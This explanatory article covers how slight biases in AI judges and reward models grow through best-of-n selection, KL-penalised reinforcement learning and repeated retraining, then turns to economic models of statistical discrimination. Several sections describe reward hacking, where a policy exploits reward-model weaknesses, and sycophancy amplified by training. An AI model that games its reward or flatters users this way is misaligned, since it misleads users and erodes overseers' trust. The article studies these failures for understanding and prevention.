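# How small biases in AI judges amplify through selection and training loops

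## How AI judges decide what a model learns

An AI judge is a model that assesses written answers to help developers evaluate, select or train a language model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting the next word across a large body of text. In a second phase, called post-training, developers shape how the model responds to requests. For much of this phase, they collect answers, have them graded, and make the model more likely to produce answers like those with good grades. A simple program can often grade mathematics and programming answers by comparing the result with the known solution or running the code. Advice, summaries and essays can't be checked this way, so people or another model must grade them, and developers now often use a model.

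An AI judge can have a slight bias towards a feature that doesn't make an answer better, such as length or a confident tone. A model trained on the judge's verdicts may pick up a bias of about the same size or a much larger one, depending largely on how training uses the verdicts.

### From a prompt to a preference

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a real comparison from a public dataset. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions change, and recommended checking recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

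That answer was more current than the other, but it was also longer and more cautious. Training on such a pair normally uses only the prompt, the two answers and the winner, so the reason for the choice is lost. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) lists this as one of the method's core limitations. It adds that the answers usually come from the model being trained, so the model's own habits determine which answers the judge can choose between.

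Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training changes those probabilities. The "base policy" is the model before a given training step. A model chooses its answers partly at random, so a developer can give the base policy the same prompt several times and get different answers. A judge then compares the answers in pairs or scores each one. Preference data is a collection of these comparisons, each with its prompt and winner. When a model rather than a person picks the winners, researchers usually call this AI feedback.

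### Prompted judges and reward models

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for grading. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a well-known set of these instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge receives the user's question and two answers, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its comparison briefly, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. It is also told to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which the prompt's writers evidently expected to influence a judge.

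Telling a judge to be impartial doesn't test whether it is, but bias from the order of the options, at least, is easy to test for. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed their judges every pair in both orders, so that a preference for one position would change the verdict.

Many developers now also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks the model to act as a museum curator and suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. One of the rubric's ten items requires exactly five artefacts, which leaves little room for taste. Another requires "informative and engaging language", which depends much more on the judge's taste.

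A reward model is a model trained on comparisons between answers to give each answer a numerical score. Developers usually build one by taking an existing language model and adding a small component that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. Since the training data contain winners and no scores, they need a rule that connects the two. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry rule, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, then

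P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 55%, a lead of 1 point to about 73%, and a lead of 3 points to about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded winners as probable as possible under this rule. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual winner. This penalty is 0.31 when the winner scores one point above the loser and 1.31 when it scores one point below, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

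The rule also converts a bias in the preference data into a difference in score. Suppose the labels favour the answer with bullet points in 55% of pairs where the two answers are otherwise equally good. A reward model that fits those labels well will score the answer with bullet points about 0.2 higher. This extra score for a feature, other things equal, is the reward gap, written b.

### What training does with the verdicts

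The most direct method is to keep the answers that the judge scores highest and train the model to imitate them. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. In his worked example, a reward model scores four answers to each of five prompts, and the developer can keep either the best answer to each prompt or the five best answers overall. The second option keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another, because that prompt's best answer scored only 0.6. The judge then influences which tasks the model practises, as well as how it answers them.

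Best-of-n uses the same selection without training the model. The system draws n answers, the judge scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This makes best-of-n convenient for studying a judge's influence, since a researcher can raise n and see which answers the judge picks.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The updated policy then generates new answers and the cycle repeats, often over thousands of batches. The judge therefore eventually scores answers that the base policy would rarely have generated. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift too far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

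The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which training subtracts from the judge's score when the model departs from the base policy. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The penalty is zero when the two policies behave identically and large when the trained model often produces text that the base policy would almost never produce. Developers choose the penalty's weight, and the lower it is, the further the judge's scores can pull the policy from its starting point. Optimisation strength, the inverse of this weight, measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

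Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, measuring both against the base policy. Hahm and colleagues note that it implicitly optimises the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. An AI judge can still shape what the model learns, because a prompted judge may have picked the winners in the data. *Thomson* (2026) describes a recent model trained with both methods, direct preference optimisation first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

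### How widely developers use AI judges

Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method in post-training, and it has spread largely because it costs less than human feedback. By Lambert's figures, a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while one from a capable model costs less than a cent. The practice goes back at least to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model compares two answers against a principle from a written list. Anthropic still uses a similar method. According to its announcement *Claude's new constitution*, its model Claude uses the company's current statement of principles to produce several kinds of data that can be used to train future versions of Claude, including rankings of possible responses.

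Other developers have tied the judge more closely to the model it judges. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with the model in training, which grades its own answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. According to the report, this makes scoring very robust and requires few human labels. Any preference the model has for its own way of writing, however, affects both the answers it writes and the grades it gives them.

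*O-Researcher* (2026) trains a model to write research reports. The reward is based mainly on a judge's score for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, with smaller terms for tool use and correct formatting. The reports grew steadily longer during training. This could mean that the model learned to write in more detail, as the developers believed, or that the judge favored longer reports, and the increase in length alone isn't enough to tell which.

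It is also hard to tell from a judge's test results how it will behave in training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for producing preference data cheaply, compared several judges on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well judges pick the better answer. A specialised reward model scored higher than the team's prompted judge. But in early experiments, models trained on the reward model's scores came out significantly worse, and the team chose the prompted judge. Developers also don't always check a judge against people's preferences before training on it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an experimental branch, separate from the released model, in which the team trained a judge for open-ended helpfulness and then optimised a model against it. The team had compared the judge with model-generated labels, but not with the preferences of people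 who speak the Indian languages concerned.

These published recipes do not show what share of all training relies on AI judges. Lambert points out that industrial practice is less transparent than the research literature, and that many companies still regard human preference data as a major technical advantage.

### Bias and random error

Judge bias is a systematic preference for a feature that does not make an answer better. The test in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is to hold the quality of the answers fixed, vary something irrelevant such as tone or formatting, and see whether the verdicts shift in a consistent direction. The paper distinguishes bias from failures of knowledge or reasoning, such as accepting an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7. These failures need not be random, since a judge may make the same mistake every time a question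 comes up, but they are not tied to a feature that the model could add to any answer.

Random error has no preferred direction, so over many comparisons it is far less dangerous than bias. Suppose two judges compare pairs of equally good answers, and one answer in each pair has bullet points. One judge makes only random errors and picks the bulleted answer half the time. The other has a slight bias and picks it 55% of the time. The table shows how many more times bulleted answers win than lose.

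| Comparisons | Average surplus from the bias | Typical surplus, in either direction, from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Nobody could reliably tell the two judges apart after 100 comparisons, but after a million the bias outweighs chance a hundredfold. This is because the surplus from bias grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, while the surplus from chance grows only with its square root. The bias will therefore affect a training run that pools a great many verdicts, even if the people who inspected a sample of them did not notice it.

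A judge that picks the worse answer 30% of the time at random gives a weaker signal, so the developer needs more comparisons to learn the same thing, but the pooled verdicts still point towards the better answers. More data does not correct a bias, and neither does making the judge more consistent. Lambert mentions the common trick of setting a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Verdicts then vary less from one run to the next, but a judge that leans towards bullet points will still do so, and more predictably.

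Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data are "low-noise and high-bias". This is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measurement, and human labellers have shared tastes too. If the rule holds even roughly, switching from human to AI labels replaces error that averages out with error that remains however many labels are collected.

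### Three ways a small bias could grow

A bias that survives averaging does not necessarily grow. A judge that picks bulleted answers 55% of the time might just produce a model that uses bullet points slightly more often. But the effect could become larger in three ways.

Stronger selection is one way a judge's small bias can grow. With two answers to choose from, a small reward gap only occasionally decides the winner. Choosing among more answers or using a lighter KL penalty gives the same gap more influence over what the model ends up writing.

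Repeated retraining can also amplify a judge's bias. The judge selects from a model's outputs, the selected outputs train the next version, and the judge then selects from what that version writes. Each round therefore starts from answers that already contain more of the feature the judge favours. Both stronger selection and repeated retraining can amplify a bias even when the judge's preference stays the same.

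The remaining route is a change in what the model becomes good at. This requires the model's skills to respond to the rewards, so a fixed preference alone is not enough. If a judge undervalues good work of some kind, training may do less to improve the model at it. The model then becomes worse at that kind of work, and scores that were unfairly low at first become accurate. This could begin as in Lambert's example of keeping the best answers overall, where a type of task whose answers score low can drop out of the training data.

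## The mathematics of selection and retraining

When a judge's preference stays fixed, three numbers determine how the feature it favours grows: the reward gap b, the optimisation strength a, and the share of the base policy's answers that already have the feature.

### One training run with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty searches for the policy with the highest value of

average score − (1/a) × KL divergence from the base policy

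For each prompt, exactly one distribution over answers reaches the maximum, and it has a simple form:

new probability = base probability × e^(a × score) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(a × score) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. In this idealised form, training only re-weights answers that the base policy could already give. If one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7 when a is 1 and by about 148 when a is 5.

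Now split the answers into a share p that have the feature and a share 1 − p that don't. Suppose that the judge's score is the quality of the answer plus a bonus of b for the feature. Suppose also that quality is independent of the feature, so that good and bad answers are equally common in both groups. Quality then changes the total weight of both groups by the same factor and drops out of the ratio between them. Only the bonus remains:

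new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(ab)

The odds are the share with the feature divided by the share without it, so a share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The gap and the optimisation strength enter the formula only as the product ab, so strong optimisation makes up for a small gap. A gap of 0.08 at strength 50 has the same effect as a gap of 4 at strength 1. Yet in otherwise equal pairs, a judge with a gap of 0.08 picks the option with the feature 52% of the time, compared with 98% for a judge with a gap of 4.

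### When the feature and quality are related

Independence is a strong assumption. Longer answers often contain more information, for example, and confident ones may come from a model that knows the subject. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed, but their theorems on optimisation hold for any feature that a researcher can measure. For the KL-penalised optimum they prove that

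change in the feature's share = Cov(feature, e^(a × score)) / Z

The covariance refers to the base policy's answers. It is positive when answers with the feature tend to have larger weights than the rest. If each answer either has the feature or lacks it, the formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(a × score) among answers with the feature and m₀ is the same average among answers without it. The feature spreads on a given prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the feature under the base policy. It equals 0.25 when half the answers have the feature, 0.09 when a tenth do and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, so the same difference in weights moves a rare feature much less.

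When optimisation is weak, the exponential is nearly a straight line, which simplifies the comparison. On a single prompt, the feature spreads if answers with it have a higher mean score than answers without it. Over a set of prompts, it spreads if the covariance between the feature and the score, averaged over the prompts, is positive. These results are guaranteed only up to some optimisation strength, which depends on how the scores vary.

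Beyond that limit, a few very high scores can reverse the direction, as Shapira and colleagues prove with a small construction. For illustration, suppose half of the base policy's answers have the feature and all of these score 1. Of the other half, one in a hundred scores 3 and the rest score 0. Answers with the feature score much higher on average, and training at strength 1 raises their share from 50% to 70%. At strength 3, however, the few answers that score 3 carry so much weight that the share falls to 20%. A feature with a lower mean score can also spread under strong optimisation if a few answers with it score extremely well. A developer therefore can't be sure from the average gap in a reward model's scores whether strong training will make a feature more or less common.

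Win rates can mislead too. Suppose all answers without the feature score 0. Four-fifths of the answers with it score 0.85 and win 70% of their comparisons, while the remaining fifth have a serious fault and score −4. Answers with the feature then win 56% of comparisons against answers without it, but their mean score is −0.12. Shapira and colleagues prove in general that a group can win almost every comparison and still have the lower mean. In this example, the weakest training makes the feature rarer, but above a strength of about 0.07 the high-scoring majority outweighs the faulty answers and the feature spreads. Converting a win rate into a single reward gap is safe only if the gap is about the same for all answers.

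All these results describe the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that practical algorithms such as PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, are designed to approximate it when training runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough. Stopping early usually leaves the model closer to where it started.

### Many rounds of a slight preference

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a retraining loop. Their motivating case is an image generator that offers several pictures for each request. Users pick one, and the picks become training data for the next generator. The same mathematics applies when an AI judge picks among written answers.

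In each round the model produces K outputs, and the judge picks one with probability proportional to e^score. With two outputs this is the Bradley-Terry rule. The next model learns to reproduce the picks. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, as K becomes large, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^score and rescales. This is the KL-penalised optimum at strength 1. Each further round multiplies by e^score again, so t rounds are equivalent to a single run of strength t. A developer who only retrains on selected outputs is therefore still optimising for the judge's score, even without reinforcement learning. The equivalence assumes that the judge's scores stay fixed and that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly.

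A judge that prefers a feature by 52 to 48 when two answers are otherwise equally good has a gap b equal to the natural logarithm of 52/48, or 0.08. If 10% of the base policy's answers have the feature, its odds start at 1 to 9 and grow by about 8% per round.

| Rounds | Share with the feature, large K | Share with the feature, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 14% |
| 50 | 86% | 45% |
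| 100 | 99.7% | 86% |

The covariance formula gives the same result for ten rounds. At strength 10, the feature's presence has e^0.8, or about 2.23, times the weight of its absence, so the increase is 0.09 × 1.23 / 1.12, or just under 10 percentage points.

With K = 2, growth is about half as fast. The preference matters only when one answer has the feature and the other doesn't. Such pairs make up 18% of the total at the start, and the answer with the feature wins 52% of them instead of 50%. The first round therefore raises the share from 10% to 10.36%, compared with 10.74% for large K. Either change would be hard to notice in an ordinary comparison of one model version with the next.

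Ferbach and colleagues also describe where the loop ends. In each round the average of e^score rises by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of e^score / highest possible e^score

The factor (K − 1)/K is one half for K = 2 and approaches 1 for large K. The increase continues as long as scores vary, so their variance must eventually shrink to zero. If the original model gives the highest-scoring outputs nonzero probability, the loop converges to those outputs alone, in their original proportions. When quality is independent of the feature, all of these outputs have the feature, however small b is. A smaller gap in scores delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it.

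### A single choice among many answers

A loop with a hundred rounds applies a great deal of optimisation. Best-of-n applies much less, although it always takes the top answer. An answer wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower. Let U be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-n then multiplies that answer's probability by n × U^(n−1). With n = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes about seven times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Shapira and colleagues derive the matching theorem:

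change in the feature's share = n × Cov(feature, U^(n−1))

For best-of-n this is exact, provided that there are no ties for the highest score, and only the ranking of the answers matters.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the feature adds 0.1 standard deviations to an answer's score. If 10% of answers have the feature, best-of-16 raises its share to about 11.7%. The e^(ab) rule gives the same increase at a strength of about 1.7, with scores measured in standard deviations. Even choosing the best of a million answers would raise the share only to about 15%, because the winner usually has much higher quality and the small bonus seldom decides the outcome.

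The same bonus has a much larger effect when the answers hardly differ in quality. If all 16 were equally good apart from the bonus, the judge would pick one with the feature whenever at least one was available, which happens 81% of the time. The effect of a bias therefore depends on its size relative to the spread of the other scores. Training on the winners also narrows that spread. If a new model reproduced the best-of-16 winners exactly, the standard deviation of its scores would be only a little more than half its previous value, so the same bonus would equal nearly 0.2 standard deviations in the next round.

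Organisational psychologists have studied a similar process in company promotions. In 1996 Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich simulated a company with eight levels, equal numbers of men and women at the start, and a slight bias against women in performance ratings. When gender accounted for 1% of the variation in ratings, women ended up with about 35% of the top positions. The odds that a position was held by a woman fell by an average of about 8% at each of the seven promotions, about the same rate as the 52–48 judge produces in the opposite direction.

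Martell and Emrich returned to the subject with Robison-Cox in *Simulating Gender Stratification* (2007), which used a more detailed model. In the simulations, smaller companies tended to have more women near the top, partly because employees went through fewer competitions on the way up. Developers can run a retraining loop for as many rounds of selection as they choose, whereas a company's hierarchy limits the number.

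The effect in the 1996 simulation also depended on its assumptions. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated it and found that the male advantage took decades of ordinary promotion cycles to build up. The advantage required a constant difference in mean ratings, equal variation within each group, and a low, random rate of departures. When they relaxed these conditions, less bias accumulated if more people left or if departures depended more on performance. Differences in variance between men and women often had a larger cumulative effect than differences in the mean. This agrees with the theory of strong optimisation, in which the highest scores can matter more than the average.

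### Adding reference data

The retraining loop ends in a single kind of output only if each model trains on nothing but selected outputs from its predecessor. Developers can also add reference data, such as human writing or samples from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this can keep the loop close to its starting point. If λ is the ratio of selected outputs to reference data, and λ is below 1/(K − 1), then

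KL divergence from the reference data ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The bound holds after any number of rounds. Because it covers every possible preference, however extreme, reference data must make up more than half of the total for K = 2 and more than 94% for K = 16. The other theorem shows that the judge still has some influence, because the average of e^score stays above its level in the reference data.

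A slight bias needs much less. If 10% of answers in the reference data have the feature, a direct calculation gives the level at which the share eventually settles for the 52–48 judge with large K.

| Reference data in each round | Final share with the feature |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 11% |

The first few percentage points of reference data make the most difference, and at 8% the share already settles at about 29%. While the feature is rare, the judge increases it by about 8% per round. If reference data make up more than about 8% of the mixture, they dilute the feature faster than the judge increases it, and it persists only because the reference data keep supplying it. For a judge with a 55–45 preference, this threshold is about 18%. These figures assume that the reference data are free of the bias, but text collected from the web may already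 contain outputs that a similar judge selected.

### Loops with several models or a changing judge

The theory so far assumes one model and a judge whose preferences never change. Work from 2026 relaxes both assumptions, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on each other's outputs as well as their own. Each also trains on some real data and on outputs that users have selected. If the share of real data is large enough for both models, the pair settles at the same stable outcome wherever it started. In a one-model loop, training on more selected outputs moves the model towards the users' preference. When one of two models trains on more selected outputs, the other model changes too, and its outputs return to the first model's training data. At the stable outcome, this feedback can weaken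 the effect of selection or reverse it.

Their simplest example pairs a caption writer with an image generator and represents each by two numbers. The users' score depends only on the caption writer's first number. Selection pushes this number up by 1 and the other down by 1, so without feedback the score would rise by 1. The image generator's response makes it fall by 0.5 instead. The example is flawed because, with these numbers, repeated training would move the pair further and further from the balance point. But the same reversal can occur in a pair that does settle, if the other model's response turns the push far enough from its original direction. In a larger simulation by the same team, stronger selection for one model kept improving that model's score but lowered the other's when the two were closely coupled.

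A preference in one developer's judge could therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse the same tendency in a second developer's model trained on the first developer's outputs. But Zhang and colleagues prove that the possible damage is limited. As long as real data stay above the required share, the gap between the models' final scores and those of models trained only on real data is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

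The judge can change as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie et al., 2026) studies the case where users' tastes drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, any type of output can become the only one the model produces and the one users prefer. A type with a large enough initial lead takes over completely, so the result depends on the starting point as well as the original preference. An AI judge's preferences could drift in the same way if the judge is also the model being trained, as in DeepSeek-V4's grading method.

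According to the paper's introduction, even a slight preference is enough for one type of output to take over. The theorem guarantees this only if that type already makes up more than three-quarters of what the model produces and users' tastes are already close to it. It doesn't show what happens to a small early lead when tastes drift.

Enough reference data again leads to a single outcome, whatever the starting point. Wei and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for this, but it is very strict. If users' choices are about as sharp as in the Bradley-Terry rule, with rewards between −1 and 1, the condition allows less than 0.3% of the training data to come from the model. They note that their constants describe the worst case and that a larger share can be acceptable in practice.

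Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, consider a reward model that developers refit on the policy's latest outputs. Changing the policy affects both its current scores and the reward model that will score it next. They derive an exact formula for each effect under standard mathematical assumptions. Ordinary training algorithms include only the effect on current scores, so the policy can move towards answers that the reward model overrates, and refitting on those answers can reinforce the error. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse".

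Refitting could also correct the error, since accurate labels for overrated answers should bring their scores down. In the team's tests on small neural networks, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

### Conditions under which growth fails

A difference in quality can cancel the bias. If answers with the feature are worse and the judge deducts an average of 0.08 points for this, the 52–48 preference disappears. A slight bias can therefore persist only where the feature does little harm or the judge fails to detect the harm. For example, a judge that gives clarity even slightly more weight than length would select against padding that makes an answer harder to read. A deliberate deduction from the score can also cancel the bias, and Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops agreement with false beliefs from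 increasing.

Optimisation may also be too weak to make a rare feature common. For a feature to rise from a share of p to one half, the product of the gap and the optimisation strength, ab, must reach the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. With a gap of 0.08, a feature that starts at 10% needs a strength of about 27, and one that starts at 1% needs about 57. At strength 1, the 10% feature gains less than one percentage point.

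The direction of the preference can vary from prompt to prompt. A judge might favour bullet points in instructions but penalise them in letters of condolence. When the gap is +0.08 on half the prompts and −0.08 on the other half, the effects nearly cancel if optimisation is weak or the model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If the model can distinguish them, strong optimisation makes the feature more common on the first kind and rarer on the second. At strength 50, a feature that starts at 10% on all prompts reaches 86% on the favourable ones and almost vanishes on the rest. Its average share rises to 43%, because a share that starts at 10% can rise by up to 90 percentage points but fall by only 10.

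Whether the gap's sign varies across prompts also depends on how one defines the feature. Support for a particular political position may gain on some prompts and lose on others, while agreement with the user gains on both. Shapira and colleagues observe that a reward model can learn to favour agreement even from data that represent both sides of an issue equally. The sign can still vary, however. On questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, they measured a gap in favour of agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

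Finally, selection can change a feature's share only if some of the base policy's answers have the feature and others don't. Otherwise p(1 − p) is zero and no reward gap has any effect. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a base policy is confident enough in its own knowledge to ignore the user's opinion, a bias towards agreement has almost nothing to amplify. Selection can still amplify a very rare feature, but it must be very strong. A feature that appears in a millionth of answers would need a strength of about 173 to reach half of them at a reward gap of 0.08. In practice, it would most likely never appear in a training run with 100,000 sampled answers, so the judge would have no chance to reward it.

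## Economic models of discrimination by Phelps, Arrow, and Coate and Loury

In the simulated company of Martell, Lane and Emrich, the effects of a slight bias in ratings built up over seven promotions, although the employees never changed. Real employees, however, decide how much to study or train based partly on whether they expect an employer to recognise the result. Labour economists examine the consequences in the theory of statistical discrimination, which began with papers by Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973.

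Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that arises because a decision-maker uses group membership to estimate a quality it cannot observe. For example, an employer who can't tell how productive an applicant will be may consider the average productivity of applicants of the same race or sex. The employer need not dislike anyone, whereas in Gary Becker's earlier theory employers discriminate out of distaste for a group. According to Fang and Moro's 2010 survey, *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Phelps started from an unexplained difference between groups and asked how employers with imperfect information would respond to it, while Arrow showed how initially identical groups can end up with different levels of skill.

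### Phelps's estimate of skill

In Phelps's model each applicant takes a test, and the score equals the applicant's true skill plus a random error. A score far above the group's average usually owes something to luck, so a sensible employer moves the estimate part of the way back towards that average:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group mean

The best weight w follows from the size of the mistakes. The estimate differs from the true skill by w × error − (1 − w) × (skill − group mean). If the error is independent of skill, the average squared mistake is

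w² × V(error) + (1 − w)² × V(skill)

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. A larger w lets in more of the test's error, while a smaller w ignores more of the real differences between applicants. The sum is smallest at

w = V(skill) / (V(skill) + V(error))

If skill and error both follow bell curves, this estimate equals the applicant's expected skill given the score. With a perfect test, w is 1 and group membership is irrelevant. As the test gets noisier, w falls toward 0, where the employer treats everyone in a group almost alike.

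Suppose that skill in one group has a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, and that the test's error also has a variance of 100. Then w is one half, and an applicant who scores 120 has an estimated skill of 110. Phelps considered two ways in which a second group could differ. In the first case, its mean skill is lower, say 90, and the test is equally accurate. An applicant from this group who scores 120 has an estimated skill of 105. In the second case, the groups have the same mean, but the test is less accurate for the second group. If its error variance is 300 for that group, w falls to one quarter. A score of 120 again gives an estimate of 105, but a score of 80 gives 95, compared with 90 in the first group.

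The less accurate test therefore hurts the strong applicants in a group and helps the weak ones. If employers pay each worker the estimate, both groups earn 100 on average. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, concluded that this is not economic discrimination between groups, since average pay matches average productivity in each. They also objected to Phelps's assumption that the test predicts skill better for black workers than for white workers, citing evidence from college admissions that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted grades less reliably for black students.

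Aigner and Cain added risk-averse employers to the model, which produced a difference in average pay. In the example, once an employer knows a worker's score, the remaining variance in the worker's true skill is 50 with the better test and 75 with the worse one. Risk-averse employers will therefore pay the group with the worse test less, even though both groups have the same average skill.

### Less accurate tests, lower investment and fewer jobs

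Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz (1983) let workers choose how much to invest in skill before they meet an employer. In the version that Fang and Moro present, an investment of X raises a worker's skill by bX and costs cX²/2, where b and c are fixed numbers. An extra unit of investment raises the expected test score by b, but it raises pay by only w × b, because the employer gives the score a weight of w. The worker stops investing when this gain equals the extra cost, cX, so

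X = w × b / c

A worker in the group with the less accurate test gets less credit for each unit of skill and so acquires less skill. With the weights of one half and one quarter, the second group invests half as much as the first. If b²/c is 20, investment adds 10 points to skill in the first group and 5 in the second. Average pay then differs by 5 points, and employers who compare the groups will find a real difference in productivity. Both groups had the same natural ability, and the gap would disappear if the tests became equally accurate. The gap is proportional to the difference in w, so a slight difference in accuracy has only a slight effect.

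Competition for a small number of jobs can magnify such a difference. Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch (1996) observed that a more accurate test spreads the employer's estimates further apart. In Phelps's model the variance of the estimates is w × V(skill), so in the running example their standard deviation is about 7.1 in the first group and 5 in the second. The first group therefore has far more of the highest estimates. With equal numbers of applicants from both groups and no investment, the shares are as follows.

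| Lowest estimate that gets a job | Share of all applicants hired | Share of jobs that go to the group with the better test |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 20% | 60% |
| 110 | 5% | 78% |
| 115 | 1% | 93% |

Cornell and Welch proved more generally that if employers receive more signals about applicants from one group, the probability that this group fills every position approaches one as the number of applicants per position grows. This advantage depends on jobs being scarce. In the example, if there were jobs for more than half of the applicants, the group with the less accurate test would get slightly more of the jobs, because fewer of its members have very low estimates.

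### Arrow's self-fulfilling beliefs

In Phelps's model and its extensions by Lundberg and Startz and by Cornell and Welch, the groups differ from the start in either average skill or the accuracy of the test. Arrow's model in *The Theory of Discrimination*, a 1971 working paper published in 1973, does not need such a difference. As Fang and Moro describe the model, firms have skilled and unskilled jobs. Anyone can do the unskilled job, but the skilled job requires training that a worker must pay for in advance. A firm can see a worker's race for free but must spend an amount r to find out whether the worker has the skill. The firm pays the skilled wage only to workers who turn out to have the skill.

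Suppose that a share q of a group has the skill. Testing one worker then brings the firm an average gain of q × (value of a skilled worker − wage). Competition between firms raises the wage until this gain only just covers the cost of the test, which means that

wage = value of a skilled worker − r/q

When a smaller share of a group has the skill, the firm needs more tests to find one skilled worker, so it can pay that worker less. If a skilled worker is worth 100 and each test costs 20, the skilled wage is 75 in a group where 80% have the skill and 50 in a group where 40% do. Two equally skilled workers earn different wages because firms have different beliefs about their groups.

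Workers train if the skilled wage exceeds the unskilled wage by more than their training costs. If the unskilled wage is 30, training raises a worker's wage by 45 in the first group and by 20 in the second. Suppose that in both groups 80% of people could train for 45 or less, and 40% for 20 or less. Then 80% of the first group and 40% of the second will train, just as the firms believed. Both beliefs are self-confirming, meaning that each leads firms to act in a way that makes it true. If firms had believed that 80% of the second group were skilled, that would have come true as well.

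Arrow's version leaves a problem unresolved, which Fang and Moro mention in a note. A worker without the skill earns nothing in the skilled job and 30 in the unskilled one, so no such worker should agree to take the skilled job.

### Coate and Loury's hiring standard

Coate and Loury (1993) turned Arrow's idea into a more complete model in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* They held wages fixed and equal for both groups because unequal pay for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect. So employers in the model can discriminate only in deciding who gets the better job.

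Each worker first learns what it would cost to become qualified for the better job. The cost varies from person to person, but its distribution is the same in both groups. The worker then decides whether to invest. The employer sees the worker's group and a test score, but not the decision. Qualified workers tend to score higher, although some unqualified workers also score well.

The employer combines the score with its belief about the group. If it believes that a share q of the group is qualified, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a worker with score x is qualified:

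q × f₁(x) / (q × f₁(x) + (1 − q) × f₀(x))

Here f₁(x) is the density of scores among qualified workers, or how common a score of x is among them, and f₀(x) is the density among unqualified workers. The employer gains from giving the better job to a qualified worker and loses from giving it to an unqualified one, so it sets a standard, s, and gives the job to everyone who scores at least s. If the employer has a more favourable belief about a group, it sets a lower standard for that group because it needs less evidence from each member.

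Workers compare their chances with and without the investment. If F₁(s) is the probability that a qualified worker scores below the standard and F₀(s) is the same probability for an unqualified worker, then

benefit of investing = value of the job × (F₀(s) − F₁(s))

This benefit is zero when the standard is so low that everyone gets the job or so high that nobody does. In between, it rises to a single peak and then falls. An employer can therefore discourage investment by setting the standard too low or too high.

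Workers invest if the benefit is at least as large as their cost. Let G(c) be the share of workers whose cost is c or less. A belief q confirms itself when

q = G(benefit of investing at the standard that q leads to)

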